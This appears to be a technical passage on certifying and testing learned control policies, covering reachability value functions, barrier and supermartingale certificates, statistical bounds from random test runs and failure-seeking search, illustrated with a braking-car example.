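As with the merged decision diagrams, if the error in W is at most E, the sign of W is reliable only where |W| > E. The unsafe region therefore contains every state where W < −E (the inner set) and lies within the set where W ≤ E (the outer set).

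However, the bound limits the learned function's distance from the discounted value function, whose safe set in the usual formulation includes some unsafe states. Bounding the true unsafe region from inside and outside therefore requires a formulation in which discounting does not change the value function's sign.

### A network checked by a solver

*Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj et al., 2026) uses such a formulation, with a running cost that is negative inside a target set and zero elsewhere. The value of a state is the lowest total cost that any sequence of inputs can produce, with the cost at time t weighted by e^(−λt). The weights are positive, so the value is negative exactly when some sequence of inputs takes the system into the target. If the target is a crash and the input is a disturbance such as wind, a negative value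 means that some wind would cause a crash from that state.

In continuous time, this value function satisfies

λV(x) = cost(x) + min over u of ∇V(x)·f(x, u).

Adding a constant ε to V raises the left side by λε and leaves the right side unchanged, because a constant has no slope. A uniform error of ε therefore produces a residual of exactly λε. Solanki and colleagues prove a converse, that if the residual is at most ρ everywhere, the error is at most ρ/λ, provided that the network is also accurate enough at the boundary of the problem.

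Their test system is the double integrator, a point that moves along a line with an acceleration u between −1 and 1. The target has radius 0.5 around the origin, the cost runs from −0.5 at its centre to zero at its edge, and λ is 1. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 40 sine units on a box in which position and velocity each run from −2.5 to 2.5. They then wrote the trained network as a single exact formula, which a computer can differentiate without approximation. The minimum over u was also easy to remove, because u enters linearly and the minimum must therefore lie at −1 or 1.

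The remaining step was to check with dReal, a satisfiability solver, whether the box contains a point where the residual exceeds 0.1. Such solvers search for numbers that make a logical formula true. dReal handles formulas with sines and exponentials, but only up to a chosen numerical precision δ. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such numbers exist. The other possible result, "δ-satisfiable", means that a slightly loosened version of the formula has a solution, which may be a false alarm. With δ set to 10⁻⁸, dReal returned "unsatisfiable". The residual is therefore at most 0.1 throughout the box, and dividing by λ = 1 gives an error bound of 0.1.

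The continuous-time residual of 0.1 is a rate per second, while a discrete residual accumulates over a single step, so 0.1 cannot be used directly as ρ in the formula ρ/(1 − γ). With the 0.05-second steps used in training, γ is about 0.951, and the formula would give an error bound of about 2.05, four times the width of the true function's range (−0.5 to 0). A discrete residual would have to stay below about 0.005 to give the same error bound of 0.1.

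### Does the outer set exclude anything?

With an error bound of 0.1, the inner set contains the states where the network's output is below −0.1, and all of them can reach the target. The outer set contains the states where the output is at most 0.1. This is the whole box, because the true value is never positive and the network's output is within 0.1 of it.

Even with a tighter error bound, the outer set would still include every state. If the error were at most 0.001, for example, the output would be at most 0.001 everywhere, so no state could be excluded. States that can never reach the target have a value of exactly zero, and states that reach it only after a long time have values just below zero, so no positive error bound can separate the two groups. If the target is a crash, the method can prove that a state can lead to a crash but never that a state is safe.

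This weakness does not show up in the double integrator. Given enough time, some sequence of accelerations brings the point to the origin from any position and velocity, so the true set is the whole box. The outer set would also be the whole box for a system in which half the states could never reach the target.

Discounting also limits the inner set. A state that needs t seconds to reach the target has a value no lower than −0.5e^(−t), which rises above −0.1 once t exceeds about 1.6 seconds. Even with a perfect network, the inner set would therefore exclude every state that needs longer than that to reach the target.

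The error bound also has a gap. Solanki and colleagues' theorem needs a bound on the mismatch at the boundary, but they report only the residual for the experiment. A trajectory starting at position 2.5 with velocity 2.5 leaves the box whatever its acceleration, so the value at that point depends on states where nobody checked the equation. A separate numerical solution on the same box differed from the network by only about 0.01, which suggests the network is accurate but does not prove the missing bound.

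### Bounds from both sides on a grid

Tabbara and colleagues find the same problem with zero values in a different formulation. If later margins are discounted by a factor γ at each step, the discounted margin tends to zero even for a run that stays 30 m from every obstacle. Every safe state then has a value of zero, and any allowance for error makes that value negative. They conclude that when the only requirement is to avoid failure, the calculation can identify safe states only without a discount.

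Without a discount factor, the Bellman update is not a contraction, so the method bounds the value function directly. It divides the state space into cells and bounds the smallest and largest safety margin in each cell, using a known limit on how fast the margin changes with the state. For each cell and action, it also lists every cell the system could enter next. The lower bound on the value assumes the system enters the worst of these cells, and the upper bound assumes it enters the best. A cell's states are all safe if its lower bound is positive and all unsafe if its upper bound is zero or below. The method splits each remaining cell in two along its longest side and repeats the calculation.

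The false solutions described earlier do not affect the result, because every exact solution of the undiscounted equation lies at or below the true value. The program starts from the margins and only lowers its values, so it stops at the highest solution, which is the true value. It stops after finitely many sweeps because each value always equals one of the finitely many margins on the grid.

The main test used the simulated car, which moves at constant speed and can only steer. Its state has two position variables and one heading variable. Without refinement, the calculation took 2,529 seconds at a grid setting of 0.025. The standard toolbox took 8,046 seconds at the same setting and gave no guarantee. Another tool with guarantees, ROCS 2.0, took 13.4 seconds at 0.025 and 11,941 seconds at a much finer setting, but both times it found a smaller set of states from which the car could reach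 the target safely. These times are only roughly comparable because the three programs use different programming languages and the toolbox solves a continuous-time problem.

The guarantee covers only the discrete times at which the car's position is checked. With a step of 0.3 seconds and a speed of 1, the car travels 0.3 units between checks, and on a straight path it could cut almost 0.01 units into the round obstacle without being in collision at any check. The car is never more than 0.15 units from a checked position, so a lower bound above 0.15 rules out a collision at any time.

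The bounds also depend on which steering commands the test allowed, which were full left, straight on and full right. If the real car can also steer gently, the lower bound still holds, because extra options can only improve the best achievable margin. The upper bound may fail, because gentle steering might save a car that the three commands could not. A proof that failure is unavoidable must therefore consider every action the system can take.

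These bounds describe V*, the best value any policy could achieve. To bound a particular policy's V^π, the calculation would use that policy's action in each cell. A cell that straddles a switching line contains states where the policy takes different actions, so the bounds for that cell would have to account for both. Cells near a misplaced threshold would then be among the last to get a verdict.

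### Replacing the equation with inequalities

Proving that a set of states is safe does not require an accurate value function. Yang and colleagues consider exact verification of the equation almost impossible for a neural network, which never satisfies it perfectly, so they verify two weaker conditions. With negative values meaning failure, they are:

- if W(x) ≥ 0, then h(x) ≥ 0
- if W(x) ≥ 0, then W(x′) ≥ 0, where x′ is the next state under the policy.

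If every state where W is zero or above meets the safety requirement and leads to another state where W is zero or above, then any run that starts in such a state stays safe forever. Checking single steps therefore covers runs of any length, without needing a discount or an error bound.

For the car, W = min(d − v²/10, 20 − v) is enough. The policy never increases the speed, so 20 − v never falls. The other term, d − v²/10, stays constant while the car brakes. It falls while the car coasts, but only until braking starts at d = 2v, which is at least v²/10 for any speed up to 20 m/s. W is zero or above at exactly the states from which the policy is safe, but it is not the value function. At 60 m and 15 m/s, W is 5, while the true margin is 7.5 m.

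Yang and colleagues check the conditions with mixed-integer linear programming. A ReLU network is linear for any fixed set of active units, so the program gives each unit a binary variable and searches for a state that violates a condition. If no such state exists, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the counterexample goes into the training data. Because each call to the solver finds only one counterexample, they first use a faster gradient-based search to remove as many as possible.

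Training on counterexamples tends to shrink the certified set, sometimes to nothing. To counter this, the method pushes the network to include states that meet the requirement and enter the certified set within one step. It produced a verified network on all nine tasks tested, five of which appear below.

| Task | State variables | Final proof (seconds) | Safe states certified |
|---|---|---|---|
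| Double integrator | 2 | 0.5 | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3.9 | 96% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 171.5 | 40% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 311.9 | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |

The percentages are estimates from simulated runs of 100 steps. The final proof for the robot arm took 5.5 seconds, but reaching it took 15 calls to the solver and about 14 minutes of further training.

The robot dog example shows why the check is worthwhile. An earlier, unverified network classified a starting state as safe, but the dog started there and went on to violate its distance limit. The verified network classified every state on that run as unsafe.

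Here too, failure to certify a state is not evidence that it is unsafe, because about 60 per cent of the safe states for the cart and pole lie outside the certified set.

The solver needs piecewise linear functions, so in seven of the nine tasks Yang and colleagues replaced the dynamics, the safety requirement or both with neural network approximations. They did not bound the error of these approximations, so the proofs for those tasks do not apply to the original equations.

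### Barrier certificates

In continuous time, a barrier certificate is a function B such that the set where B ≥ 0 contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and no run leaves the set. If B is smooth, the last condition only concerns the edge of the set, where B = 0. ∇B·f must not be negative there, so that the motion never points outwards.

ReLU networks have no gradient at their kinks, and the edge of the set usually crosses many of them. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proves that the kinks need no separate treatment. A ReLU network divides the state space into regions and is linear in each. Under mild conditions on the set, no run can leave it if and only if, within each region, the motion at the edge never points outwards, judged by that region's slope. An earlier exact method by Zhang and colleagues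 also had to examine the combinations in which regions meet at the edge. If n regions meet at one point, there are 2ⁿ − 1 such combinations, while the new condition needs fewer than n checks.

The algorithm takes one point where the network is positive and one where it is negative, then repeatedly halves the line between them until it locates the edge. It then moves from region to region along the edge. This search finds every region only if the edge is connected. In each region, an optimiser looks for a point where the motion leads outwards, which would disprove the certificate. If the optimiser finds no such point, dReal tries to prove that none exists. For linear dynamics, the optimiser alone can determine whether one exists.

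Ren and colleagues tested 24 networks on four systems with two to six state variables. They verified 17 and disproved 7, taking between 4 seconds and 8.6 hours per network. Zhang and colleagues' method verified five of the seven networks for the two-dimensional system, but on all the others it either gave no verdict or ran out of memory. Verification time depends on the size of the network as well as the number of variables. In the six-dimensional system, a network with two layers of 8 units took about 6 minutes, and one with two layers of 12 took 8.6 hours.

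A controller may be safe even if its certificate is disproved. The counterexample shows that some run leaves the certified set, but that run may never reach a failure. Testers have to simulate from that point to find out.

### Certificates for random dynamics

When the dynamics are random, a state has many possible successors, so a certificate can instead constrain its expected next value. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current one. If it is also never negative, and falls on average by at least a fixed amount at each step until a task is finished, then the task finishes with probability 1.

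Finding such functions usually means solving a hard optimisation problem. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that an ordinary expected return can supply one. In the simplest case, the policy must keep returning to a target set. It earns a reward of 1 at every step spent in the target and 0 elsewhere, so its discounted return V is at most 1/(1 − γ). The certificate is

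W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(s).

Each step outside the target brings the next reward one step closer and removes one factor of γ from its discounted value, so on average V rises and W falls. If the expected time to reach the target is at most H steps from every state, W falls by an average of at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) per step. Discounting does not invalidate this proof, because the proof depends on W decreasing, not on its sign.

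One example is a number that starts at 100 and halves at each step, with random noise of up to 0.1 either way. It must settle between −1 and 1 without first falling below −1, which takes seven steps. The certificate W is in effect a discounted count of the steps remaining. With γ = 0.99, it starts at about 6.8 and reaches zero once the number has settled.

Abate and colleagues tested the idea on a 20-by-20 grid where each move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and slips sideways otherwise. For each of eight requirements, they compared a policy that meets it with probability 1 and a policy that does not. They computed the value functions exactly by solving linear equations. The check accepted every certificate for the policies that succeed with probability 1 and rejected every certificate for the others, including one for a policy that succeeds with probability 5/6.

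The theorem covers only policies that succeed with probability 1, so it cannot certify a policy that fails once in a million runs. It also assumes a set of states that the system never leaves, which the user must find separately. If the requirement is only safety, finding such a set with no failure states in it already proves the requirement. The value function adds to the proof when the policy must also reach a goal or keep returning to one.

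The certificate check does not depend on where W came from, so an approximate value function would work if it passed. Abate and colleagues leave neural networks and continuous state spaces to future work. In those settings, a failed check could result from either a flawed policy or an inaccurate estimate of its value.

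## What random test runs can establish

Random testing requires only a way to run the policy and the system, whereas the proofs in the previous section required equations for both. It therefore also works on a controller that a supplier delivers as a program whose code can't be inspected.

### The chance of missing a failure

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of runs. One run is clean with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds for the others, these probabilities multiply, and n runs are all clean with probability

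(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each run of the car starts 60 m from the wall at a speed drawn uniformly between 0 and 20.1 m/s. The policy fails above 20 m/s, so the probability of failure, p, is 0.1/20.1, or about 0.5 per cent. The probability of 100 runs without a crash is 0.61, so a tester who stops there will probably miss the fault. The tester needs 601 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one crash.

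In practice the tester doesn't know p and has to infer an upper bound from the clean runs. The bound is the value of p at which n clean runs in a row would have a probability of only 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. A hundred clean runs of the car give an upper bound of 3 per cent, six times the true failure rate.

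A short series of trials reveals very little about a policy's true success rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports success rates for automatically generated robot policies from ten trials per task. Even if all ten trials succeed, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the true success rate runs from 72 to 100 per cent.

The 95 per cent confidence level means that a policy whose failure rate exceeds the bound would have less than a one in twenty chance of completing such a series without a failure. It is not the probability that this particular policy's failure rate is below the bound, which also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the test.

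### When some runs fail

If k of the n runs fail, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ, where 1 − δ is the required confidence:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i from 0 to k.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i runs fail. With k = 0, the sum reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is exact in the sense that its confidence is at least 1 − δ for any sample size. If 5 of 1,000 runs of the car fail, about the expected number, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is 1.05 per cent.

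*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to accept or reject policies that can only be queried from outside. Showing at 90 per cent confidence that a policy fails in at most 5 per cent of runs takes 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one fails, 306 if ten fail and 1,202 if fifty fail.

The main experiments used 10,000 runs per setting and counted a run as a failure if the policy missed its goal or exceeded a safety budget. One policy for a simulated car failed in 4.6 per cent of runs but was rejected because the upper bound on its failure rate, 5.1 per cent, was too high. Each policy was tested under nine noise settings, and all nine bounds had to hold together with 90 per cent confidence, so each bound needed a higher confidence level. Testing only this one setting would have given a bound of about 4.9 per cent, and the policy would have passed.

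### The most extreme value in a sample

The statistician Samuel Wilks proved a related result in 1941. With confidence 1 − Rⁿ, at least a fraction R of any continuous distribution lies below the largest of n independent draws from it. This is false only if all n draws land in the lowest fraction R, which happens with probability Rⁿ. For 95 per cent coverage at 95 per cent confidence, 59 draws are enough.

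Covering the same fraction between the smallest and largest draws is harder because both ends of the range are now uncertain. The confidence from n draws falls to 1 − Rⁿ − n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹, so the number of draws needed rises to 93.

Random testing finds the car's fault only if at least one run draws a speed above 20 m/s, so the largest speed drawn must exceed a fraction R = 20/20.1 of the range. Wilks's formula again gives 601 runs for 95 per cent confidence that this happens.

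A tester can also apply the result to clearances. After 59 runs, with 95 per cent confidence, at least 95 per cent of all runs clear the wall by more than the worst run observed. The result does not limit how badly the remaining runs can go. The worst observed run also may not help the tester find the fault. From 60 m, the car's margin is 2v − v²/10, which is 0.199 m at both 19.9 m/s and 0.1 m/s, so the smallest clearance may come from a car that is barely moving.

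### From clean runs to a safe controller

To conclude from n clean runs that a controller will fail in at most 3/n of its runs in service, a tester needs four premises:

- The runs are independent.
- Their starting states and disturbances follow the distribution that the controller will meet in service.
- The simulator behaves like the real system.
- The policy in service is the policy tested.

The simplest way to break independence is to repeat the same test. Suppose a tester runs the car 600 times but uses only 20 different speeds, 30 times each. The car is deterministic, so the repeats add no information, and the chance of missing the fault is about 0.9 instead of 0.05. GS and colleagues guard against hidden repetition by resetting the simulator before every run and drawing a new starting state and new noise. Pooling results from different tasks also makes independence harder to justify.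 *Memory Without Curation* (2026) pools results this way for robot policies and acknowledges that it treats the outcomes as exchangeable, which is a weaker assumption than strict independence with one common success rate.

The data must also be independent of the claim they support. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) use recorded data to estimate which states a controller can keep safe. Their basic guarantee holds for a set of states fixed in advance. If the same data are also used to find the set, they call the result a candidate that needs a separate argument to certify it. A tester who narrows the operating range until it contains no recorded failures has the same problem, and the simplest remedy is a fresh set of runs.

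The choice of distribution can change the result by orders of magnitude. In the table, the car, the policy and the 60 m start stay the same, and only the distribution from which the tester draws the speed changes.

| Speeds drawn | Runs that fail | Chance that 100 runs are all clean | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 15 to 20.1 m/s | 1.96% | 0.14 | 152 |
| Uniform, 0 to 20.1 m/s | 0.50% | 0.61 | 601 |
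| Bell curve, mean 12 m/s, standard deviation 2 m/s, cut off at 20.1 m/s | 0.0006% | 0.9994 | about 494,000 |
| Uniform, 0 to 20 m/s | 0 | 1 | no number is enough |

The bell curve may well be the right choice for estimating how often cars in town will crash, but that estimate no longer applies if the car moves to faster roads. Results from simulated tests of aircraft collision avoidance also depend on the mix of encounters. The bell curve is a poor choice for finding out whether the policy has a fault. Drawing more runs from high speeds finds the fault sooner, and directed searches automate that choice. The last row shows what happens if the tester rounds the top of the operating range down to 20 m/s.

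A small error in the simulator can have the same effect as the rounding. A car travelling at v m/s and braking at a m/s² needs v²/(2a) metres to stop and has 2v metres available, so it fails above 4a m/s. If the real brakes deliver 5 m/s² but the simulator uses 5.1, simulated failures begin at 20.4 m/s, which is outside the operating range, so no simulated run fails. If the simulator uses 5 but the real brakes deliver 4.9, real failures begin at 19.6 m/s and the real failure rate is 2.5 per cent, five times the simulated rate.

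Sensor noise can matter even more. GS and colleagues tested a policy that failed in 2.9 per cent of runs in a simulated navigation task. When they added random noise to its measurements, scaled to 5 per cent of each sensor's range, the failure rate rose to 39 per cent. When they added 10 per cent noise to its actions instead, the rate was 3.0 per cent. More runs in the noise-free simulator would have given a more precise estimate of the original failure rate, but would not have revealed the policy's sensitivity to sensor noise.

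The last premise fails whenever somebody improves the policy. Retraining a neural network can change its output at any state, including those where earlier runs went well, so the count of clean runs must restart from zero. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad policy passes. If each test has a 1 per cent chance of passing a bad policy, a team that submits twenty bad versions has an 18 per cent chance that at least one passes. The team can compensate by requiring higher confidence from each test, as GS and colleagues do for their nine noise settings.

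### The cost of very low failure rates

The number of clean runs needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate to be ruled out, so testing alone is infeasible for some systems. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the classic paper on this problem by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Flight-control software may process ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a mission, and could fail on any of them. The permitted failure probability per input is therefore about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

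Software that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the expected wait for the first failure is still 114 years. By the rule of three, showing at 95 per cent confidence that the software meets the requirement would take three times as long, even if nothing failed. Faster simulation helps, but finishing in one year would mean simulating about 3.4 million years of operation in that time, and the result would then depend on the simulator modelling such rare events accurately.

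Butler and Finelli examine two ways to reduce the testing a program needs, one of which is to extrapolate from repairs. Engineers test the program, fix each bug they find, and use the falling failure rate to estimate the final version's reliability instead of testing that version from scratch. In one program that Butler and Finelli analyse, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the flight-control target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

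Suppose a redundant system has three separately written programs vote on every output, and each program fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, at least two fail together about three times in 10¹² executions, which at one execution per second gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anything from zero to about 10⁻². Confirming independence at this level would take as much testing as measuring the system's failure rate directly. Where researchers have been able to check for independence, the evidence has generally been against it. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

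This argument applies to extreme requirements. Butler and Finelli themselves accept that testers can measure moderate failure rates, and that a system that handles one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case.

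Cars on public roads have a less extreme target, but testing for it still takes a great deal of driving. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) treat each mile as an independent trial and calculate that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that their rate is no higher than this. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, and the evidence would apply to the final software only if nobody had changed it in that time. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

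A single death would end the clean record, so they also calculate how many miles it would take to estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent. The estimate needs about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years of driving by the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show an injury rate as low as the human one.

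### Testing a learned safe set

*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) uses the same binomial bound to test a learned value function like those in the previous section. The function is a network that estimates the best achievable safety margin at every state. The states from which it predicts unavoidable failure form a "neural reachable tube", and the states where its output exceeds a chosen level form the candidate safe set. Lin and Bansal draw N states independently from the candidate set, simulate the network's policy from each, and count the k runs that fail. With confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the set is unsafe, where ε comes from the Clopper–Pearson formula with β in place of δ.

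Scenario optimisation is one of two routes to this formula. It treats each simulated run as a constraint, discards the k worst runs, and finds the smallest limit that the rest satisfy. A general theorem then bounds the share of unseen runs that would break the limit. With k = 0, this is Wilks's one-sided result.

Conformal prediction uses the fact that if N + 1 states are drawn independently from the same distribution, the last state's clearance is equally likely to have any rank. It therefore exceeds the (k + 1)th worst clearance of the other N with probability (N − k)/(N + 1). This probability is an average over all the samples a tester might have drawn. For a guarantee from a single sample, Lin and Bansal use the full distribution of the safe fraction, which gives the same binomial sum as the scenario method. They also prove that split conformal prediction, the standard form, reduces to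 a scenario problem in general.

The running example has three vehicles that must not collide and nine state variables, too many for the usual grid methods. In one candidate set, 731 of 3,684,118 simulated runs failed. With 90 per cent confidence, at least 99.979 per cent of that set is safe. An earlier version of the method could certify only sets in which no sampled run failed. Allowing some failures raised the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81, while the guaranteed safe fraction fell from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent.

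Most of the results use a β of 10⁻¹⁶, which makes an unlucky sample practically impossible. With no failures, the number of runs needed is roughly ln(1/β)/ε, so this level of confidence takes only about 12 times as many runs as 95 per cent confidence. For the car, that means 7,387 clean runs instead of 601. By contrast, reducing ε a thousandfold takes a thousand times as many runs.

The guarantee applies to the set as a whole, weighted by how the tester samples states from it. The unsafe 0.02 per cent could be scattered or concentrated in a thin band along the edge of the set, where a vehicle in difficulty is most likely to end up. A verified lower bound on the value function, such as the one from Tabbara and colleagues' grid method, covers every state in its safe set. Lin and Bansal give up that coverage to handle nine variables, and their method needs only simulated runs, whatever the form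 of the network.

### A test of robot policies

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds random testing into training. The paper applies the method to a cart and pole and to a four-rotor drone with twelve state variables. Training starts on a small region of starting states, certified as safe using a linear model of the system. Once the policy satisfies all its safety limits on a set of training scenarios, the program tests it on new ones, each with a random starting state from the region and a random disturbance. The program adds any failure to the training set, retrains the policy and restarts the test from scratch. If the policy passes, the program enlarges the region and repeats the cycle.

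Passing the test means that, with 99 per cent confidence, at most 1 per cent of scenarios violate a limit. A fixed-length test would need 459 runs without a violation to show this. The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the starting region for the cart and 224 times as large for the drone. Curcio and colleagues also trained four policies per system with standard reinforcement learning, three of them with added safety measures. None of these policies passed, and in the final regions they violated a limit in 7 to 20 per cent of scenarios for the cart and 15 to 54 per cent for the drone.

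A 1 per cent limit is loose for a safety requirement. The car's policy in the running example fails in 0.5 per cent of runs, so it satisfies the limit. It would complete 459 runs without a crash about one time in ten.

Curcio and colleagues also tested how well the certificates transfer. The final policies worked on a physical cart and a physical drone, and the version trained with noise flew the most smoothly, even in wind from a powerful fan. Policies from the first stage of training had also passed the statistical test, but on the smaller region. One of the two first-stage cart policies failed to stabilise the cart, and neither first-stage drone policy completed its course in a second, more detailed simulator. The researchers conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer. But the final policies had also trained for longer and on harder scenarios, so the experiment cannot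 separate the effect of the region's size from that of the extra training.

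## Searching for failures instead of sampling at random

Random testing needs 601 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the car crash from 60 m, and it ignores most of the information in each run. A car that stops 1.9 m from the wall has passed, but it came much closer to failing than one that stops 10 m away, and a slightly different speed may give a worse result. Directed testing uses the results so far to choose the next run.

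Such a search can look for any failure, look for the most likely failure, or estimate the probability of failure. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) define these goals separately in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. Suppose the car's speed follows the bell curve used earlier, centred on 12 m/s. A falsifier, which looks for any failure, may then return any speed above 20 m/s. The most likely failure is just above 20 m/s, and the probability of failure is about six in a million.

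### Minimising the safety margin

The usual approach to falsification is to minimise the safety margin. The tester picks a starting state, runs the simulator and records the smallest margin of the run. The tester then uses an optimiser to choose another starting state, and repeats this until a margin turns negative or testing reaches a set limit. If an input such as the throttle varies during the run, the tester describes it with a few numbers, perhaps one setting for every five seconds, and optimises those as well.

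The robustness function of signal temporal logic gives the margin for more complicated requirements. At a single instant, the robustness of "speed below 120" is 120 minus the speed. "Always" takes the smallest value over a time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. For the requirement that the car's distance to the wall is always at least zero, these rules give the smallest distance during the run, which is V^π.

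From 60 m, the car's margin is 2v − v²/10. It rises to 10 m at 10 m/s, then falls and crosses zero at 20 m/s. A simple descent method estimates the slope from two runs at neighbouring speeds, then changes the speed in the direction that lowers the margin. The table shows two such searches. Each step is five times the slope, and speeds are kept within the operating range.

| Step | Speed, first search (m/s) | Margin (m) | Speed, second search (m/s) | Margin (m) |
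|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 9.6 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 14 | 8.4 | 6 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 18 | 3.6 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 20.1 | −0.201 | just above 0 | just above 0 |

The first search finds the fault. The second moves towards a standstill and finds nothing, although its margins match the first search's until the last step. The search always reaches the fault when it starts above 10 m/s and always moves away from it when it starts below that speed.

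The standard remedy is to restart from a new random speed. About half the operating range lies above 10 m/s, so five searches have a 97 per cent chance of finding the fault, usually in a few dozen runs. This takes far fewer runs than random sampling because descent can start anywhere in a range 10.1 m/s wide and still reach the failing band, which is only 0.1 m/s wide.

Some faults aren't surrounded by a wide region where the margin gradually shrinks. Suppose a neural network imitates the car's policy but, because of some quirk of training, never brakes at speeds between 13.00 and 13.01 m/s. Just outside that band the margin is still about 9.1 m, so the results there give no sign of the fault, and descent would find it only by accident.

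The choice of score also affects whether the search finds a failure. Dividing the car's margin by its speed gives 2 − v/10, which has the same sign as the margin but falls steadily as speed rises. Descent on this score reaches 20.1 m/s from every starting speed.

A poorly designed score can also hide part of a requirement. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) tests an engine controller that must always keep the vehicle below 100 mph or the engine below 4,300 rpm. At 90 mph and 3,000 rpm, the margins are 10 and 1,300, and the score is the larger of the two because the requirement uses "or". Raising the speed to 99 mph leaves the score at 1,300, so the score doesn't guide the optimiser towards higher speeds. ForeSee, one of the tools described in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), avoids comparing the margins. It minimises the margin for one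 part of the requirement at a time and uses a tree search to decide which part to try next.

### Coverage

Restarts help only if they reach parts of the range that earlier searches missed. A coverage measure shows how thoroughly the runs have covered the space of possible tests. Dang (2018) presents coverage as a way to judge the quality of testing when it has found no bugs.

A simple version divides the car's speed range into 20 equal cells and counts how many contain at least one run. Starting a descent in every cell is certain to find the fault, because ten of the cells lie wholly above 10 m/s. A single random run in every cell also gives full coverage, but the run in the top cell misses the fault nine times out of ten, because that cell stretches from about 19.1 to 20.1 m/s and only a tenth of it fails. Coverage measures only which cells have been tested, at whatever cell size the tester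 chose, so full coverage can miss a fault narrower than a cell.

Some methods look for failures while maximising coverage. In a thesis at Arizona State University, Khandait presents one such method, PySOAR-C, for systems whose inner workings the tester partly knows.

### Estimating a probability with importance sampling

An optimiser finds examples of failure but does not measure the failure rate. In the first search above, one of the four speeds led to a crash, but this does not imply a failure rate of 25 per cent, because the optimiser chose those speeds for being dangerous.

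Importance sampling corrects for such a choice. Let p(x) be the probability density of test x in service, and q(x) the density from which the tester actually draws. The estimate from n independent runs is

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σ 1_fail(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where 1_fail is 1 for a failing run and 0 for any other. If the tester draws a certain test a thousand times as often as it occurs in service, each failure there counts for a thousandth.

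If the tests in the bell curve example instead draw speeds uniformly from 19 to 20.1 m/s, about 91 of 1,000 runs crash. At the failing speeds, the bell curve's density is about 0.00006 and the uniform density is 0.91, so each crash has a weight equal to their ratio, about 0.000067. Adding the weights and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct failure rate, 6 × 10⁻⁶, with a standard error of about 10 per cent. Drawing from the bell curve would take more than 16 million runs to reach the same precision.

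The estimate is unbiased only if q gives some probability to every failure that can occur in service. If the policy also crashed between 5 and 6 m/s, the true failure rate would be about 0.11 per cent, more than 180 times higher, but the estimate above would not change. Drawing half the runs from p guards against this, since no weight can then exceed 2, but the tester still needs enough runs to encounter the second fault.

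Finding a good q also requires a search. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of runs, keeps those with the smallest margins, fits a new distribution to them and repeats. This can go wrong in the car example. If speeds start out uniform, the worst tenth of runs contains both very fast and very slow cars, and a single bell curve fitted to both groups is centred near 10 m/s, the safest speed. Fitting a separate curve to each group solves the problem here.

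A good policy also fails so rarely that early batches contain no failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato and colleagues therefore learn from the failures of weaker policies, including those from earlier in training. An early version of the car's policy might brake at 1.8 seconds' warning and so fail at every speed above 18 m/s, about the top tenth of the range. A model trained on those failures would predict that high speeds are dangerous. Testers could then concentrate on those speeds when evaluating the final policy, using importance weights to keep the estimate unbiased.

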